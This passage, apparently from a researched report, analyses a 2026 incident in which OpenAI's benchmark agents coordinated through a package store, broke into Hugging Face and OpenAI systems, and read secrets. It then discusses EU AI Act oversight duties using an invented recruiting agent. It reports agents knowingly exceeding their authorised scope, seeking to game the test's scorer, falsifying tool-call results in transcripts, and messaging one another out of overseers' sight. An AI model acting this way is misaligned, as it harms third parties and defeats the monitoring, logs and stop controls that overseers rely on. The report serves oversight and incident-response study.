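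Checking that the legs alternate would not reveal a shift of one frame, because they would still alternate. The laboratory could catch the shift by checking that each label changes in the frame where the speed crosses the threshold. A short program could do this for every video without using an AI model or reading the agent's trace, but only someone who knows how the labels are produced would think to write it.

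## Agents that reached outside systems in 2026: how long it took to notice

OpenAI monitored the traces of its employees' coding agents, but not those of the agents in its research tests. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 test agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in less than three days, but OpenAI took about nine days to learn that the intruders were its own agents.

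The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the company ran the test in closed environments but without the safeguards it uses in its products, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol.

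### The warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI's agents fetched software packages from a shared internal store, and some agents in training began leaving notes for one another there. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked others to upload a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a way through the store to the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and noticed that agents were getting online without permission.

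On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it went down. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

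Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. On 27 June, it mostly failed to act. Its responders read the alert, investigated it and correctly identified the source, whereas nobody at Knight Capital read the e-mails about Power Peg. An earlier alarm would not have changed the responders' decision. They may have thought the activity was normal because the test asked agents to attack software.

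What they learned was also not shared widely. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They therefore approved repairs to the store without knowing that the agents had been using it to work together.

### From the attack to its discovery

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an AI research group, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. OpenAI let them work at its offices for a total of six days. The table combines their findings with OpenAI's timeline.

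| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal data to an agent for the first time |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Credentials for Hugging Face's live systems appear on the agents' message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators |
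| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI raises an alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
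| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and the company ended it on the Monday. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own AI tools did much of the detection and analysis. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the disclosure described the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents, but that Hugging Face did not yet know which model powered it.

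OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. At the time, its own computers held transcripts of the attack.

A security tool raised the alert on 19 July when it detected unusual use of accounts on OpenAI's internal systems, which the agents had gone on to attack. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI that way, but OpenAI made the connection because its agents had also attacked OpenAI.

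OpenAI's staff did not stop the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, though they suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face then shut out the rest by cancelling their access, which worked whether or not the agents understood what had happened. One agent thought the refusals meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, and other agents were still active inside OpenAI six days later.

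Even after the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of the company's stores. These secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack.

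Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were more interested in how OpenAI would mark the test than in finding the answers. The first explanation, as Fortune (2026) described it in July, was that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code that proves success on any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. They hoped to find information about this scorer on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have simply submitted the code.

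The evidence on motives comes from an AI analysis of the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Fortune's explanation therefore seems correct but incomplete. A monitor that looked only for copied answers could have missed an agent studying how to deceive the scorer.

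The agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

No agent told a person, and a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. One agent that found a private key in a log called for urgent containment, but it posted this on the message board. A reporting tool in the software around the model would give agents a way to reach a person, although most of these agents never considered contacting one.

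### What a person could have read

In the first three hours after the main message board opened, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or one every nine seconds. Someone who knew about the board could just about have kept up that night, but might not have understood much. The first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", an agent's request for ideas about a task it thought impossible. By the end of 13 July there were about 63,000 messages, not counting files. Reading them at nine seconds each would take more than 157 hours, longer than the agents took to write them.

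Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and nobody could have read them all in time. Even a transcript of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, takes 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. At that length, one person would need about 34 working years to read all 1,300.

Hugging Face had a similar problem with a smaller record. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's forensic report, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the agents' preparations on other companies' systems. At one minute per action, an analyst would need about 293 hours to review them. Hugging Face used AI models to decode most of what the agents had encrypted.

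Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI for most of their analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, and it produced well over a thousand pages. Some of its errors went unnoticed for a while, and its analysis often reflected the point of view of the agent under review. For example, one agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had themselves been GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have.

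The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7 per cent of them, agents had falsified the result of at least one tool call, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. That is consistent with the falsified transcripts only if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning, so it may have been the better evidence.

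Counting entries in the package store would have helped a person more than reading any of this text. Agents needed the store only to install software, but by 20 July the part they used as a message board held about 20 million entries. Wijk and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5 per cent of the entries that were not messages came from ordinary use. An engineer who compared the number of new entries with the number of packages installed could have seen that something was wrong without knowing about the message board. The SEC suggested a similar comparison for Knight's router.

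Tracking only the total number of incidents can also hide a rise in serious ones. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that agents had sent one another unauthorised messages at a roughly constant rate throughout, but that the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, had increased sharply.

OpenAI could also have narrowed down what it had to read. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A monitor that concentrated on them would have had to cover only 22 per cent of the test.

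### Whether a monitor would have caught it

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of written reasoning on employees' coding agents rather than research runs, and the tests ran without Codex's automatic review. That left mainly security tools that watch networks and accounts, which raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. These tools detected side effects of the agents' actions, but not the plans behind them.

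OpenAI says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because so many agents were involved. Suppose a monitor missed 90 per cent of the agents that used the message board. If its errors were independent, its chance of missing all of the first 53 would be

0.9^53 ≈ 0.4 per cent.

The real chance would be higher, because the agents ran on only two models and the monitor's errors would be related. Still, a large group is easier to detect than a single agent, though much harder to understand.

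OpenAI made this claim itself, after studying the incident in detail. It doesn't give a false alarm rate, which could be high in a test where agents are supposed to attack software. In separate preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined, but it reports no false alarm rate for that either.

Wijk and colleagues could not check any of this, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded safeguards and the company's response. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. Hugging Face's statements support part of the timeline, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

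### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. The monitor should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

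The rule about pausing may matter more than the wider monitoring. On 27 June the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they could have let it continue only with proof that the alert was false, and the alert was correct.

Even an hour gives these agents time to do a lot. Credentials for Hugging Face's live systems appeared on the message board 26 minutes after the first server disclosed its data. If the monitor had raised its first alarm just as that server disclosed its data, the agents could have shared the credentials before anyone had to decide. A pause after an hour would still have come ten and a half hours before the first command on a Hugging Face server. The earlier page that OpenAI describes would have left time to prevent both the sharing of credentials and that command.

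OpenAI also needed several steps to stop the agents. It began ending ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of agent or task.

Other changes limit what agents can reach if nobody notices in time. OpenAI removed the package store from this research environment, restricted internet connections and moved high-risk agents into more strongly isolated machines. It is also setting tripwires that raise an alarm when an agent touches something that has no legitimate use.

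### Delays in other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several such cases in 2026. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had disclosed incidents going back to April. Google had a test incident in May, and in June an agent gained access to the Australian government's Medicare portal. In the table, a dash marks a missing date.

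| Incident | Began | Responsible company learned of it | Company told those affected or the public | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (public) | About 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (Australian government) | 44 to 74 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July (public) | At most about 4 months |
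| Google's tests | May | – | – | – |

The disclosure date gives only an upper limit on how long detection took, because Anthropic must have known about its incidents before it announced them, possibly for some time.

The time between discovery and disclosure matters because the owner of a system has less reason to search its logs or replace its passwords until it hears about an intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. In the Medicare case, the government found out at least 10 days after the company did, and possibly as many as 40. Hugging Face had already found the intruders itself, but an organisation with less capable security staff may depend entirely on being told by the company whose agents are responsible.

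The public record also depends on what companies choose to publish. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to release so much detail. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

### Whether detection has become faster

In its August report, OpenAI supports its claim of faster detection with a reconstruction of one known attack and targets for future alerts. Neither measures how long it took to notice an actual incident. Later incidents could provide such measurements, but comparing them with earlier ones can be misleading because incidents that nobody has discovered yet are left out.

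Suppose that four incidents begin on the first day of every month, and companies discover them after 1, 4, 13 and 26 weeks. By the end of December, companies have discovered all four incidents from June, with an average delay of 11 weeks, but only two from November, with an average delay of two and a half weeks. Detection seems to have become more than four times as fast, even though the full set of delays is the same for both months.

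A fairer comparison would count only incidents discovered within a fixed period after they happened, such as eight weeks, and would wait that long after a month ends before including it. It would still leave out incidents that nobody ever discovers.

Companies can measure the delay by staging harmless incidents and timing the response. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. If a probe imitated an agent leaving notes in a package store, the company would know when the test began and could record when the monitor flagged it, when a person read the alert and when the run stopped. The last two times matter because on 27 June the run continued after a person read the alert.

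## The EU's duty of human oversight, applied to an agent

OpenAI set its own targets for how quickly staff must respond to an alert, and can change them. The European Union will soon make human oversight a legal duty for some uses of AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and places its strictest requirements on a high-risk class. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to appoint suitable people to oversee it.

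### What the two articles require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the current text from the EU's executive, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
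- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, which psychologists call automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 does not specify how quickly the overseer must be able to do any of this.

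The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the system helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is being used.

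*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the two articles leave a gap, because the provider has to specify oversight measures but the deployer has no clear obligation to carry them out. This reading may be too pessimistic. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. It also leaves them free to organise their staff when implementing the provider's measures, which presupposes that they implement them. But if the instructions are vague, deployers have little to implement.

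### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices. Otherwise it is high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The list does not include coding agents like the one at PocketOS, or agents that tidy an inbox or stock a vending machine. Luna, the shop agent that hired and dismissed staff, would probably be high-risk if Andon Labs ran the shop in the EU.

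Many agents have no single purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if, for example, the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the law is interpreted.

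The European Commission would also treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore could not avoid the duty by having one agent read CVs, another score them and a third write the rejections. Having a person approve each decision would not remove the duty either, because the system's purpose would be the same. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people.

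An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether an agent that revises its own criteria every week would meet this condition, since the way it works changes without anyone redesigning it.

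The delay happened partly because technical standards were late, and most are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Companies therefore have no official standard yet for showing that their oversight works.

### An agent that recruits

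In an invented example, a Dutch logistics company uses an agent to recruit warehouse supervisors. The agent scores each application, emails questions to promising applicants and adjusts its criteria based on their replies. The overseer is a recruiter who receives a shortlist every Friday and can overrule it.

This agent would be high-risk. The European Commission's examples of systems that cannot be exempt include a similar one, which recommends candidates to employers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, this can hold even where a recruiter formally makes the final decision.

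After 200 e-mails, the agent finds that applicants who answer within four hours are more likely to turn up for their interviews, and starts giving points for fast replies. About 30 per cent of the qualified applicants work night shifts and tend to answer the next day, so they rank lower. Every e-mail is polite and every score follows from the criteria, but the agent now interviews hardly anyone who answers slowly, so its later data can't show whether the rule was a mistake.

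### Evidence for each ability

The company could test whether the recruiter understands the agent by giving her ten test applications and asking her to predict how the agent will rank them. If she has only read the manual, she will not expect the agent to rank two identical CVs far apart because one applicant answered a day later.

She can detect the problem through monitoring only if someone thinks to count the night workers among the qualified applicants and on the shortlist. A weekly list of names hides it, however long the list gets. Even the count would take time to reveal it. Suppose night workers' share of the shortlist drops from 30 to 10 per cent. The first ten names will then include about one night worker instead of three, but chance alone would produce one or none about 15 per cent of the time. The first fifty will include about five instead of fifteen, and chance alone would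 produce five or fewer less than once in a thousand times.

The provider should also look for bias, probably before the speed rule exists. The Act lets providers use sensitive personal data to test for bias. An agent that keeps adapting needs repeated tests, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's rules assume a single round, after which the provider deletes the data.

Awareness of automation bias is harder to establish. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the lack of clear standards for deciding when an overseer recognises it. A training certificate shows that the recruiter has heard of automation bias, but not that she resists it. To test this, the company could have her judge 100 rejected applications without the agent's scores and a comparable 100 with them. If she reverses twelve rejections in the first group and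 only three in the second, she is probably deferring to the scores. The law may not require evidence of resistance, since its wording concerns awareness of the tendency. But awareness may not be enough to prevent the bias, and the testers who rejected only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands might all have known about it.

The recruiter can interpret a score of 71 if she can explain why one applicant scored lower than another and a test supports her explanation. Suppose she attributes a low score to inexperience. Someone then copies the application, changes only the reply time and has the agent score it again. If the score rises by 15 points, her explanation was wrong. She may have relied on the agent's own explanation, such as "less committed to the role". She also needs a record of the criteria that applied each week, because a score of 71 may mean something different in April than it did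 in March.

The best evidence that the recruiter can override the agent is a case in which she put an applicant back on the list and the company interviewed that person. If there has been no such case, the company can stage one. The recruiter may lack real authority even though the software lets her overrule the agent, for example if her manager judges her by how quickly she fills posts.

Reversal is harder. Removing the speed rule after three weeks does not help the people it has already excluded. To find them, the company would have to rescore every application from those weeks, and some of them will have taken other jobs by then.

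A drill can test the stop button. Someone presses it without warning and records when the last e-mail goes out and what remains unfinished, since even an external stop can interrupt a task halfway. If the agent has asked 80 applicants to answer by Friday and the recruiter stops it on Thursday, their answers may arrive in a mailbox that nobody reads. Halting in a safe state would mean cancelling unsent rejections, keeping the interviews already arranged and forwarding incoming replies to a person. If the provider has not defined such a state, the drill can only show that the e-mails stop.

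### Stop buttons for fast and interacting agents

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14's list is realistic for agents, which may act at superhuman speed, interact with one another and reach decisions in ways people barely understand. A kill switch triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent faces a new situation. A rollback needs a known safe state to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. They also argue that providers will often lack the information needed to support an overseer, because the Act requires too little disclosure from the companies that develop the underlying models.

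Their objection to rollbacks is convincing, as the case of the rejected applicants shows. Their objection to kill switches is weaker, because a switch can respond to effects without anyone foreseeing the cause. The Chicago exchange's pause, for example, responded only to price. The software around the recruiting agent could halt the agent before it rejected more than 50 people in a day, whatever the reason for the rejections. A person with a stop button does not need a list of events, but she must notice the problem in time.

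Interaction between agents is harder to deal with. Suppose applicants start using their own agents, which answer every e-mail within seconds. Replying within four hours no longer distinguishes applicants, so the recruiting agent shortens the limit to ten minutes, and soon hardly anyone who writes their own replies gets through. The recruiter can stop her company's agent but not the applicants' agents, and she can't read their traces. If she restarts hers with the same criteria, the problem will return.

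### Control before and after the run

The recruiter could instead set the rules in advance in a document, as Baum and colleagues propose for their secretary agent. They call this document a normative agenda. It would also contain her values and the conditions for handing over to a person. After each run, she would revise it using the logs and the agent's justifications.

Baum and colleagues distinguish between proximal reasons, which concern a single action, and distal reasons, such as long-term plans and commitments. The recruiting agent may answer every question and schedule every interview perfectly but still fail to meet the company's distal aim of hiring good supervisors fairly. A human assistant would absorb that aim through training and conversation, but Baum and colleagues argue that the person in charge has to spell it out for an agent.

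For example, the agenda could have let the agent adjust the weight of existing criteria but required approval for any new one. If the software had enforced that requirement, the recruiter would have heard about the speed rule before it affected anyone. If she had written only "prefer motivated applicants", the agent could have treated a quick reply as a sign of motivation and stayed within its instructions. Careful inspection might still have revealed the mistake, but only after the first rejections.

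Baum and colleagues think their proposal is arguably in line with Article 14. Much depends on what "the period in which they are in use" means. Setting rules on Monday and inspecting the results on Friday both fall within that period if it means the months in which the company uses the agent, but not if it means only the hours when the agent is running. The first reading seems more natural, since people normally say a system is in use even when it is idle overnight.

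The list of abilities in Article 14 is a bigger obstacle because it includes interrupting the system, which an overseer can't do after a run has ended. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives providers some flexibility. But the article also requires oversight to match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so it would be odd if greater autonomy removed the need for a way to stop the system.

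Controlling the agent only before and after the run would therefore probably not be enough. The full proposal is more likely to meet the duty, because the agenda also determines when a person must step in during the run. The company would still need a working way to stop the agent and someone available to take over. The European Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements themselves, which may clarify this before a court has to decide it.

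An opinion article on Mondaq argues that people can no longer follow the most complex and consequential agents, so other machines should watch them and report to people. Article 14 leaves room for such monitors as tools but still requires a human overseer.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, at that person's expense.

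Suppose a night worker complains, and the logistics company replies that its recruiter approved every rejection. The recruiter had two hours a week to deal with 300 rejections, or 24 seconds each. Reading them properly, at four minutes each, would have taken 20 hours, so when the company drew up her timetable, it effectively decided that she would not read them properly.

Article 26 could encourage this if companies only name an overseer. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams tend to document human oversight with an organisational chart. A chart identifies the person to blame without showing that she could have prevented anything. But Article 26 also requires that the overseer have authority and support, and it places the duty on the deployer, here the company, not the recruiter. Before blaming her, the company should be able to show that she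 could see the speed rule and had the time and permission to remove it.

Baum and colleagues would hold the person who sets the agenda answerable for what the agent does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable here means owing others an account of one's reasons, and does not imply guilt. That seems fair if she really decides the rules. But if the provider fixed the criteria and the recruiter could change only the greeting in the e-mails, holding her answerable would put her back in the crumple zone, blamed for what she could not control.

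### The cost of review and Singapore's approach

Companies have a strong financial reason to give reviewers too little time. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, and tokens for 20 to 25 per cent.

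Suppose that out of every $100 in running costs, oversight costs $72 and tokens cost $23. Halving the price of tokens saves $11.50, while halving spending on oversight saves $36. The cheaper tokens would also raise oversight's share of running costs to 81 per cent. The shares will differ elsewhere, and a bank that cuts its reviews may pay for more mistakes, which these figures don't include.

Pan also describes guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator. In its AI risk-management guidelines, the regulator urges financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. Another framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, covers how to authorise an agent's actions, record them and refer them to a person.

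Singapore's framework focuses on the agent's actions rather than, as Article 14 does, on what the overseer can do. Singapore's framework may also cover agents outside the EU's high-risk class. An agent that only pays a bank's suppliers is not on the Annex III list, but Pan cites a large transfer to a new counterparty as an action that may warrant human judgement. The EU's duty will be binding on the systems it covers, while the Singapore guidelines are, in Pan's account, only recommendations.

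Pan wants banks to collect evidence on where human review catches serious problems, where it changes what the agent does, and where it only adds delay. He accepts that a check may still be needed for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

The logistics company could use such evidence to cut the recruiter's 20 hours without making her approval a formality. She might read the 60 rejected applications closest to the cut-off and 30 others at random, which would take six hours at four minutes each. The random ones are necessary because the speed rule may have ranked a good applicant well below those 60.
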